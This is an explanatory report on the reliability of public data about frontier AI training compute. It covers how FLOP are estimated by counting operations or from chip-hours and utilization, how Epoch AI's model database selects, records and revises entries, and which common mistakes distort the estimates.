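# The reliability and availability of data on frontier AI training compute

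## What is training compute, and who keeps records of it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has become the usual measure of the scale of a model's training. A few public datasets list the training compute of well-known models, from the first learning machines of the 1950s to current chatbots. The most important of these datasets comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Forecasters use the figures to project AI progress, and some regulations apply only to models above a set amount of training compute. For the leading models, however, most of the figures are estimates by outsiders, because the developers now publish little about how they train them. This raises the questions of how reliable the estimates are and whether outsiders can keep making them.

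### What a training run is, and how to count it

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The computer runs a piece of text through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass), compares the prediction with the real text, and works backwards to find how each parameter should change to make the error smaller (the backward pass). It repeats these steps until the data or the budget runs out, and the whole process is called a training run. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

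Nearly all the work in the forward and backward passes is multiplication and addition, so one can measure a training run by counting these operations. Counts from 1960 and 2026 can be compared directly. Chip time and cost are harder to compare, because a new chip does far more arithmetic in a day than an old one, and prices vary by year and by customer.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or one multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part, so working out 3.1 × 2.5 + 4.2 takes two FLOP. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, counts as two FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Nvidia's V100 chip, for example, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s for one day (86,400 seconds) would perform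 about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Older papers call this amount a petaflop/s-day. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used this unit throughout and compared it to the kilowatt-hour, since both multiply a rate by a time.

Two quantities fix most of the count for a language model. One is the number of parameters. The other is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words into which software cuts the text; "unbelievable" might become three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again, which makes six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so:

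6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Training compute can also be estimated from the chips used. For Llama 2-70B, Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilization, and is typically 30–50% for large runs. The entry for this model in Epoch AI's *Records* uses a utilization of 40%, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth. This is a favorable case, though, since Epoch AI describes Llama 2-70B as one of the best-documented recent models.

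The first sum needs one correction for many current models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the sum should count only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for an influential DeepSeek model. Thompson (2026), an analyst who keeps a large table of language models, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For that model, the active count gives about 10^25 FLOP. Using the total count by mistake gives more than 3 × 10^26, so an estimate based only on a model's headline size can be wrong by a factor of thirty, apart from any other uncertainty.

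In pre-training, the first and usually the largest phase of training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of general text or other data. Post-training covers everything after that, such as practice on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The distinction between phases used to matter little, but it matters for models like xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Thompson, xAI says the two share a base of 3 trillion parameters and differ in their post-training, so a count of pre-training compute alone would show no difference between them.

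Training compute varies so widely that people compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude, and half an order is a factor of about three. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its list of key findings, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more. An error of a factor of two is barely visible on a chart with that range, but it can determine whether a law applies to a model near a legal threshold.

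### Why forecasters care about this number

In 2018, OpenAI gave the standard argument for tracking compute. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute, and the first two are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". More compute had also led fairly predictably to better performance within many areas. OpenAI counted compute per model rather than the size of the biggest data centre because it thought the per-model figure was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

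Training compute also appeals to forecasters because it has grown steadily enough over decades that they can extrapolate the trend, which nobody can do with algorithmic ideas.

Outsiders can also sometimes estimate a model's training compute from details in a published paper. The AlexNet paper reports that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI multiplied the cards' combined speed by 5.5 days and an assumed utilization of 33%, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. It also made an estimate by counting the operations in the network, and got 0.0054.

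Training compute correlates with capability, but only loosely, and the correlation is tightest among models of similar date and design. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the later version of the same analysis, includes an appendix of important results that needed little compute. One is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, compared with OpenAI's rough figure of 79 for an earlier neural translation system. More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection of the training data.

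### From fifteen systems to 3,731

In May 2018, OpenAI published the first widely used list of training compute estimates, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It covered 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. They chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases they confirmed the figure with the people who had built the system. Girish Sastry and colleagues later added ten older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, for which they aimed to be right within a factor of ten.

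OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for training compute, based on a list of only fifteen models. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled since the list was published. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Lyzhov's doubling time was more than two years. Much of the disagreement was about which models to include, since a handful of additions to such a short list could reverse the conclusion.

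The larger dataset began as a spare-time project to collect parameter counts, which are easier to find than training compute. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos were working on it in 2021. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla announced a little over 100 entries and asked for volunteers who could spend an hour a week adding more. Anyone who could work out the parameter count of an image-recognition network from its design was qualified. Sevilla and Villalobos, with Juan Felipe Cerón, then published 139 systems in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* and offered $5 for every mistake found or system added. They acknowledged that the list favoured academic papers, papers in English, and systems they "personally found interesting or impressive".

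*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems. Its six authors worked at six institutions, including the University of Aberdeen, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used OpenAI's two estimation methods. Three other groups, Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker, were collecting similar data at the time, and the authors included some of it in their dataset with the groups' permission.

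Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, explains that the figures cover only the final training run, the one that produced the finished model. They exclude experiments and failed attempts because researchers rarely report them, so outsiders could not add them up.

After the paper's success, the group founded Epoch AI to continue the work full-time. The acknowledgements in a spreadsheet of the data, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), list twenty people who had collected entries. By October 2023, the database held over 700 notable models, Epoch AI's term for models that pass its tests of importance, and the team had added 170 compute estimates in six months (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, 2023).

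The database now holds 3,731 models. That number needs some care, because it is not the number of compute estimates:

| What the database holds | Models |
|---|---|
| All models | 3,731 |
| With a parameter count | 2,377 |
| With a training compute figure | 1,429 |
| Notable models | 1,128 |
| Frontier models (top five by training compute at release) | 138 |

Only 38% of the entries include the figure the database is best known for. The earlier count of 700 and the current count of 3,731 are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covered only notable models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the full database also includes models that staff came across in other research, such as work on biology or algorithmic progress. The number of notable models rose from about 700 to 1,128, and some of those additions are old systems entered late.

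### Who uses the figures, and whether anyone can check them

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that journalists and governments quote widely, takes its charts of notable models, parameters and training compute from Epoch AI. The 2026 edition uses a copy of the data from 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI warns that the models are hand-picked, so the dataset is not a census and its trends describe only the selected models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a set of interactive charts, uses a copy from 26 November 2026 and can colour each model by whether the developer reported the training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch AI has also named The Economist, Time, the Brookings Institution and the AI developer Anthropic among its users, and its *Making sense of AI* lists the British government's science and technology department as a partner.

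Epoch AI updates the file every day and lets anyone reuse it with credit. Agreement between two well-known charts often isn't independent confirmation, since both may show the same estimate. Even MIT's Computer Progress site, one of the former parallel projects, has displayed the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues.

No other public dataset of training compute seems to have comparable coverage. The closest is Alan D. Thompson's Models Table, which lists more than 800 language models. Thompson estimates parameter and token counts from prices, test scores, known chip supplies, news reports and private contacts at the laboratories. The free version gives these counts, which a reader could multiply together and then by six to estimate compute, but the full compute figures are in the paid version. Thompson maintains the table alone, and some of his evidence is confidential, so others cannot fully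 reproduce his estimates.

Its one real success is that Thompson put both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive disclosed that figure in November 2025. Because the two models share a base, this is closer to one correct estimate than two. Estimates for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 conflict. Thompson put it at about 200 billion parameters, and cites as a check on his method that Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, arrived at the same size. Bojie Li of Pine AI, who infers size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, estimated 3.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Thompson replies, perhaps rightly, that Li's method measures stored knowledge more than the number of parameters. OpenAI has not published the number, so the dispute is unresolved, and any compute estimate for o1 that starts from its size will vary by a factor of about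 seventeen depending on which figure it uses.

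## How does a model get into the dataset?

A model enters Epoch AI's database when someone there notices it, decides that it meets a few conditions and fills in a row of a table. Much of the row often stays blank, and staff may change any of it later. Anyone who uses the data therefore needs to know which models it includes, which fields are blank and the date of their copy.

### From release to record

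Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week. Its staff add others that they come across in the news, in announcements from the leading laboratories and on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, which sets out the rules for entry, the most prominent models usually appear within days. The dataset's main page allows two weeks for major models. Obscure ones can take months.

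Announcements in other languages need separate searches. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, chose 15 languages, from Chinese to Hebrew, and checked the first 100 results for several AI keywords in each. Chinese searches were among the most productive and found many large models that were new to the team. They then automated the process to search five languages a month, covering all 15 every three months. They also checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submissions, and models with at least a billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Searches of the academic literature found no large models that the other methods had missed.

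Once found, a model must meet three conditions: reliable documents must show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, some part of it must learn, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, qualifies without a paper of its own because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of system does not qualify because it reports no trained model. The conditions don't require openness, so a model can be included even if its developer publishes nothing about its training.

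Staff then fill in the developer, date, link and training details, such as parameters and chips, as far as they can find them. They also add notes with the evidence or arithmetic behind a number. If a model comes in several sizes, they normally enter the one that used the most compute.

Outsiders can also suggest models. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, in early 2024 the database manager reviewed each of these submissions before adding it. Reviewers checked whether the model was much larger than its peers, or had used far more or less compute than others from the same year, but they did not have to repeat all the calculations. This kind of check is much more likely to catch a misplaced exponent than an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

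Epoch AI often adds a model's training compute after its other details. Its *Database updates* explains that staff enter the easily found facts at once and may leave training compute blank until they have time to work on it. The interactive chart plots only models with a value for the quantity shown. The most recent months on a compute chart therefore omit some models that are in the database without a compute figure, as well as some that nobody has entered yet.

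### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
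- equal importance of some other kind, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Llama 2-70B qualifies on four of these grounds: citations, use, cost and history. Its estimated training cost of $1.10 million is just above the threshold.

The minimum training cost for a model to qualify on cost alone rises with the cost of the most expensive models. It passes $1 million once any model costs more than $100 million to train. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a new model now has to cost several million dollars to qualify this way. Some of the growth in the compute of notable models may therefore come from the selection rule.

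State-of-the-art performance takes more judgement to assess, and two careful people could apply the rules and come up with somewhat different lists. The model must have been the best available at the time for "a task of genuine interest". Results on a recognized benchmark can show this. A benchmark counts as recognized if it has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or its own paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, which its developers compared with rival models on a weather database. They can also use their discretion for a model that is unusually cheap for its performance.

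Epoch AI's pages give different citation thresholds. The detailed rules require more than 5,000 citations, while the main page still listed 1,000 in November 2026, as did the 2024 guide. The higher number is probably the newer rule, and the main page is probably out of date. The difference matters mostly for academic work, because many commercial models have no paper to cite, and only 40% of the records have a citation count. A researcher who needs a consistent rule can ignore the label and filter on the citation column. The filtered list will still grow, because Epoch AI updates the counts every month and a paper can pass the threshold years after publication.

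### How the choice of subset changes a chart

Besides the notable models, Epoch AI offers two subsets. The frontier subset contains the models with the most training compute when they were released, and the large-scale subset contains those that used more than 10^23 FLOP. In November 2026, the database listed 521 models as known or suspected to exceed that threshold.

The growth rate of training compute depends on which models are counted. For notable models, compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,650 and the higher one by about 3,100. The figures differ because they cover different models and periods, so a forecaster who quotes one should state which models and period it covers.

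The large-scale subset is a poor guide to the frontier because its compute threshold is fixed. In 2017, only DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero exceeded it. Grok 4 used about 5,000 times the threshold. A count of large-scale models is more useful for tracking how many organizations can now train at a scale that used to be exceptional.

That count also depends on how researchers treat models from secretive developers. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might have exceeded it but for which they lacked the details to tell. The unconfirmed group included Claude 3 and the video generator Sora. Counting that group moved Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba up the ranking of developers.

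Epoch AI has published two definitions of the frontier subset. The documentation in June 2026 and the main page in July defined it as the top ten models by training compute at release. By November, the main page and the field guide both used the top five. Epoch AI probably changed the description and left the list much as it was, since halving the number of places should have shrunk the list considerably, but its size barely changed. *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student project, counted about 137 frontier models in a copy from spring 2026, and the November documentation has 138. The only entry on the subject in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, from May 2025, mentions a clarification of the criterion without giving the old or new wording.

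Users can rebuild the ranking from the dates and compute figures. They can only rank models that have a compute figure, though, and one revised estimate can move other models in or out.

### How complete the records are

These are the shares of the 3,731 records that had a value in each field in late November 2026:

| Field | Records with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
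| Explanatory notes | 1,690 | 45% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

The full database includes many small research models whose compute staff may not have estimated yet, so the 38% does not measure how secretive developers are. The lower rows are more worrying, because few records have everything needed to estimate compute from chips. Most such estimates therefore need at least one assumption, usually about utilization.

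Even the 63 utilization figures include at least one that was calculated rather than measured. The figure for Llama 2-70B is 0.4191975017, which is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP divided by the most that the chips could have done in 1,720,320 chip-hours at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Someone at Epoch AI evidently chose a compute figure about midway between the two estimates for this model and calculated the utilization from it. That utilization therefore can't be used to check the compute figure.

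Epoch AI's confidence label reflects the most uncertain of the compute, parameter and dataset values that a record contains. A record can therefore be marked "Confident" without having a compute figure, and the label appears in 95% of records, far more than have a compute figure.

### What the search misses

Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from this period, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. It had 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. The early part of a trend line that starts in the 1950s is therefore based mostly on models that later writers considered important.

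The dataset covers specialized fields such as audio generation less thoroughly than language, even in recent years. Of the 81 large-scale models with confirmed compute in 2024, 69 were language models. Image generators, video generators and robotics systems made up a larger share of the models with unconfirmed compute. Makers of commercial video generators rarely describe their data or hardware, and robotics teams usually have to collect their own data.

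Some models never become publicly known. Rahman and colleagues cite the security products Darktrace and McAfee as typical of commercial software whose makers reveal few technical details. They could not always tell whether a company's chatbot ran on the company's own model or on one rented from OpenAI. A lab can also train a large model without announcing it, and the team had no estimate of how often this happens.

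Multinational developers are also hard to place in counts by country. Rahman and colleagues classed DeepMind's models as British until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and as multinational after that. DeepMind had built every large-scale model that they classed as purely British, so the merger alone could end the British line on their chart. Stanford HAI instead assigns a model to every country where at least one of its authors works, which can count the same model twice.

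South Korea's case shows how easily documented models can be overlooked. The 2026 AI Index credited the country with five notable models in 2025. In the Korean-language article *Korean models left out again*, Jang (2026) reports that Stanford HAI raised the number to eight after the news site ZDNet Korea and the science ministry asked it to check. Four of the eight came from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. According to Jang, part of the reason is that Korean developers differ widely in whether they publish technical reports, papers and test results, so a foreign organization that relies on public documents can easily miss some models.

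The South Korean government has reasons to care whether its country's models are listed. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the ministry announced in August 2026 which teams would stay in its competition to build a national AI model, it cited Epoch AI's notable label as evidence that all four contenders had international recognition. In June the ministry had opened a policy centre that will, among other things, collect data on Korean models and supply it to the compilers of international rankings. This should make the Korean entries more complete, but it may make comparisons between countries less fair, because a country that submits data on its models will gain on one that doesn't. The Korean-language *All four teams make the list* (Kim, 2026) noted that only the United States, China and South Korea had produced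 notable models so far that year. Less prominent releases can take months to be added, so this is weak evidence that no other country had produced one.

### A file that changes every day

Epoch AI updates the public file daily, overwriting the previous version. The counts below come from the student project, *Data Dictionary* (which documents another user's saved copy), and Epoch AI's documentation.

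| Date of copy | All models | Notable | Over 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | about 3,237 | about 981 | about 491 |
| 2 May 2026 | – | 1,011 | – |
| 13 June 2026 | 3,545 | – | – |
| Late November 2026 | 3,731 | 1,128 | 521 |

The notable list grew by about 147 models between spring and November. Stanford HAI counted only 95 notable models for the whole of 2025, so many of the additions were probably older models. Epoch AI's public descriptions of the file are sometimes out of date. In April 2026, the main page listed over 3,500 models in one place and over 3,200 in another.

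Additions like these can change a headline finding. Stanford HAI reported that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 (95 against 98 in its charts). It took its copy of the data six weeks after the year ended, when many of the less prominent 2025 models could still have been missing. It counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. By August, Kim was citing the same AI Index for 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models. That is 17 more for the three countries together, which would turn the fall of three into a rise unless the 2024 count grew by a similar amount. Stanford HAI gives the date of its copy and warns that yearly totals may not match those in earlier editions because of such additions.

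The values recorded for models change over time, as does the number of models. Under the 2024 guide, a user who found an error could leave a comment, and a reviewer would then correct the number in place. If no correction was available, staff marked the record "Wrong", which removed it from the standard view of notable models. A time stamp showed the time of a row's last edit but not its earlier contents. The changelog covers changes to the documentation and presentation, but not revisions to individual models' entries.

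Researchers can't recreate an old analysis by downloading today's file and dropping the models released since, because the file also includes older models that staff added later and revised estimates for models already listed. This is easy to overlook when using Epoch AI's sample code, which loads the current file from the web each time it runs. An unchanged script can therefore give different answers in March and November. The recommended citation includes an access date, which tells readers how old the data is but doesn't let them retrieve it. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing a saved copy of the file with their analysis, which Epoch AI's license allows, along with the name and definition of the subset they used.

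Epoch AI probably has old versions of its main table, because in 2024 an automatic script saved a copy to its Google Drive on the first day of each month. If the script is still running, Epoch AI has a monthly history that it could release or share on request. Its public list of downloads links only to current files, so outsiders otherwise depend on copies that other people kept. For instance, the *Data Dictionary* project kept the notable models as of 2 May 2026, and DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models* describes a copy from when the database had just over 2,800 models.

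## How is training compute calculated when the developer publishes the details?

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. If the developer publishes the details but no total, staff prefer to count the operations that training required, but they sometimes multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed instead. Developers usually calculate their published totals in one of the same two ways, which they can do with better information.

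### Counting the operations

A neural network layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 500 computes each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it has 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 weights, or parameters. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 1 million FLOP for the layer.

In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the error would change if each weight changed, so that it can adjust the weights. It also calculates how the error would change if each of a layer's inputs changed, which it uses to adjust the weights in the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four and the two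 passes together take six.

Training repeats both passes for every token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore about:

C = 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to study how language models improve with size. The rule is now standard. It ignores the arithmetic needed to update the weights, which is tiny because developers update them only once per large batch of text (4 million tokens for Llama 2).

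Kaplan and colleagues also left out of N the parameters in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Estimators often use the full parameter count anyway, which makes little difference for a large model. In Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, which *CWM* (2025) describes, the table has about 0.8 billion entries, or 2.5% of the total.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), which lists such counts for open models, gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, based on 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens.

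The 6ND rule underestimates training compute for models that process long texts. Attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones, partly by comparing tokens with one another. These comparisons use no parameters, so 6ND omits them, and the compute they need per token grows with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model can process at once. In a standard transformer, they add a fraction of roughly S/(12d) to the 6ND count, where S is the context length and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). Kaplan and colleagues left this term out. They mostly used a context of 1,024 tokens, for which the term adds about 5% in a model with a width of 1,600.

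Current contexts are much longer. For the Code World Model, which has 64 layers and a width of 6,144, Meta's researchers used 6N + 6dLS operations per token, where L is the number of layers. In the first stage of training, the context was 8,192 tokens, so attention added 10% to the 6N term. In the next stage, the context grew to 131,072 tokens. If every layer had used the full context, attention would have added 1.6 times the 6N term. Meta limited three-quarters of the layers to the last 8,192 tokens, which reduces the addition to just under half of the 6N term for texts that fill the context and less for shorter ones.

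Reinforcement learning needs a different multiplier. The model first generates an attempt at a task, which takes a forward pass (2N) for each token, and is then trained on the attempt, which takes the usual 6N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses 8N per token. The multiplier rises to 10N if the developer also runs each attempt through a reference model, a fixed copy that helps keep the new version from drifting too far.

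### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method uses this formula:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed, and developers often report the number of chips and the training time together, as chip-hours. Utilization is harder to determine. Epoch AI originally suggested assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. For large models, its evidence at the time ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to a reported 62% with GSPMD, the software Google used to train LaMDA. Single chips training image-recognition networks sometimes reached 75%.

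Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported the chip-hours for Llama 2-70B, so the formula gives:

1,720,320 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × (312 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 8% lower than the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from counting, most likely because Epoch AI assumed 40% utilization. At 43.5%, the two figures would match. The count is also inexact, because Meta rounded the numbers of parameters and tokens and the count leaves out attention. Including attention would widen the gap by a few per cent.

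Epoch AI had to assume more for ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, but didn't say how many bits the chips used to store each number. This affects the estimate because chips calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, since a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the faster format. The V100's peak speed in that format is 125 trillion FLOP/s.

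To reach that peak, a program has to use the chip's tensor cores, special circuits that work at full speed only if the network's dimensions suit them. Epoch AI would normally have assumed a utilization of 30% to 40%, and chose 30% for this reason:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A utilization of 40% would raise the estimate of ImageGPT's training compute to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A wrong assumption about the number format or the use of tensor cores would change the estimate more. MedBERT's developers reported neither detail for their medical-records model, which trained for a week on a single V100, and Epoch AI estimates that the omission makes its training compute uncertain by a factor of four. If ImageGPT's true training speed was lower than assumed by the same factor, its training compute was only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

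Developers can measure utilization themselves, as the Italian company Engineering Group did for EngGPT2, a small mixture-of-experts model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, reported 21% for pre-training, 14% for a phase that extended the context and 8% for a later phase on selected data. They multiplied each phase's chip-hours by its utilization rate and the A100's peak speed, added the compute for post-training, and got a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

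Counting operations for EngGPT2, with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth less than the company's figure of 5.7 × 10^22. Rounding explains some of the gap, since using a more exact 3.2 billion active parameters raises the count to 4.8 × 10^22. Attention may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI's rules favour the company's figure because they put reported figures first, even though this one comes from the hardware method.

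### Both calculations for a 2026 model

The AI company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the details for both calculations. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

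Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Reflection gives a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an average utilization of 18%. The calculation also needs the goodput, the share of the elapsed time that went into steps the final model kept. This was 77%. The run had to recover from interruptions 103 times, often repeating work done since the last saved copy, and Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. The result is:

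6,144 chips × (21.9 × 86,400) seconds × (2,250 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The two figures are within 9% of each other, but they are not independent. Reflection calculated its utilization by assuming six operations per active parameter per token, so the hardware figure depends on the same assumption. The agreement shows that the company's numbers for chips, days and tokens are consistent, but it does not test whether six is the right multiplier. Attention probably makes little difference, since Reflection puts it at about 2% of the total and five in six of Beam's attention layers cover only the last 512 tokens.

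An outsider who knew only the type and number of chips and the days of training would have made a much less accurate estimate. Assuming 40% utilization and no lost time gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about three times too high and just over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Utilization for Beam and EngGPT2 was well below the usual 30–50%, perhaps because mixture-of-experts models have to send so much data between chips. If so, the usual assumption is too high for many current models.

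These figures cover only Beam's pre-training. Reinforcement learning then occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, roughly twice the chip-time of pre-training. It did not necessarily use twice the compute, because at least three-quarters of those chips were generating attempts, a task that usually has low utilization. Calculating the reinforcement learning compute would require the number of tokens in the model's more than 100 million attempts.

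### Common mistakes

This is what some common mistakes would do to the estimate for Beam's pre-training:

| Method | Mistake | Result (FLOP) | Multiple of the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Treating a multiplication and an addition as one operation | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.5 |
| Counting | Ignoring repeated passes over the data | 1.9 × 10^24 | 0.6 |
| Counting | Using total instead of active parameters | 7.2 × 10^25 | 21 |
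| Hardware | Using the best utilization and goodput instead of the averages | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Hardware | Using the peak speed for sparse calculations | 7.3 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Hardware | Assuming 40% utilization and no lost time | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 |

Some researchers and some measuring software count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds, so anyone who takes an operation count from a paper needs to check which convention the paper uses.

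Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 marks some speeds with an asterisk to show that they assume sparsity, a technique that skips some of the calculations. Epoch AI considers these speeds relevant only to running a finished model. They are twice the ordinary speeds, so mistakenly using them to calculate training compute doubles the estimate.

Choosing the wrong number format can cause a larger error. Epoch AI found that the chips researchers used in 2018 had an average peak of 9.4 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion for 16-bit numbers, which is almost twelve times as high. It recommends assuming 32 bits for models from before 2019 and the fastest suitable format for large models from companies. Academic work is harder to judge. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most had kept the software's default settings and made no effort to speed up their training. The format affects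 only the estimated speed, since Epoch AI treats 16-bit and 32-bit operations as equal in the final count.

Repeated data can make a compute estimate too low or too high. Beam's training data contained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, which the model went through 1.73 times on average. It went through computer code 2.3 times, while Reflection used only part of its non-English web text. The published total of 23.8 trillion tokens already includes the repeats. An estimate based on the distinct tokens alone would leave the repeats out, and multiplying the published total by 1.73 would count them twice.

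There are also two measures of utilization. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Model FLOPs utilization, which Reflection reported, excludes this recalculation, while hardware FLOPs utilization, which Epoch AI records in a separate field, includes it. If a run repeats every forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter instead of six, so using hardware utilization makes the estimate a third too high.

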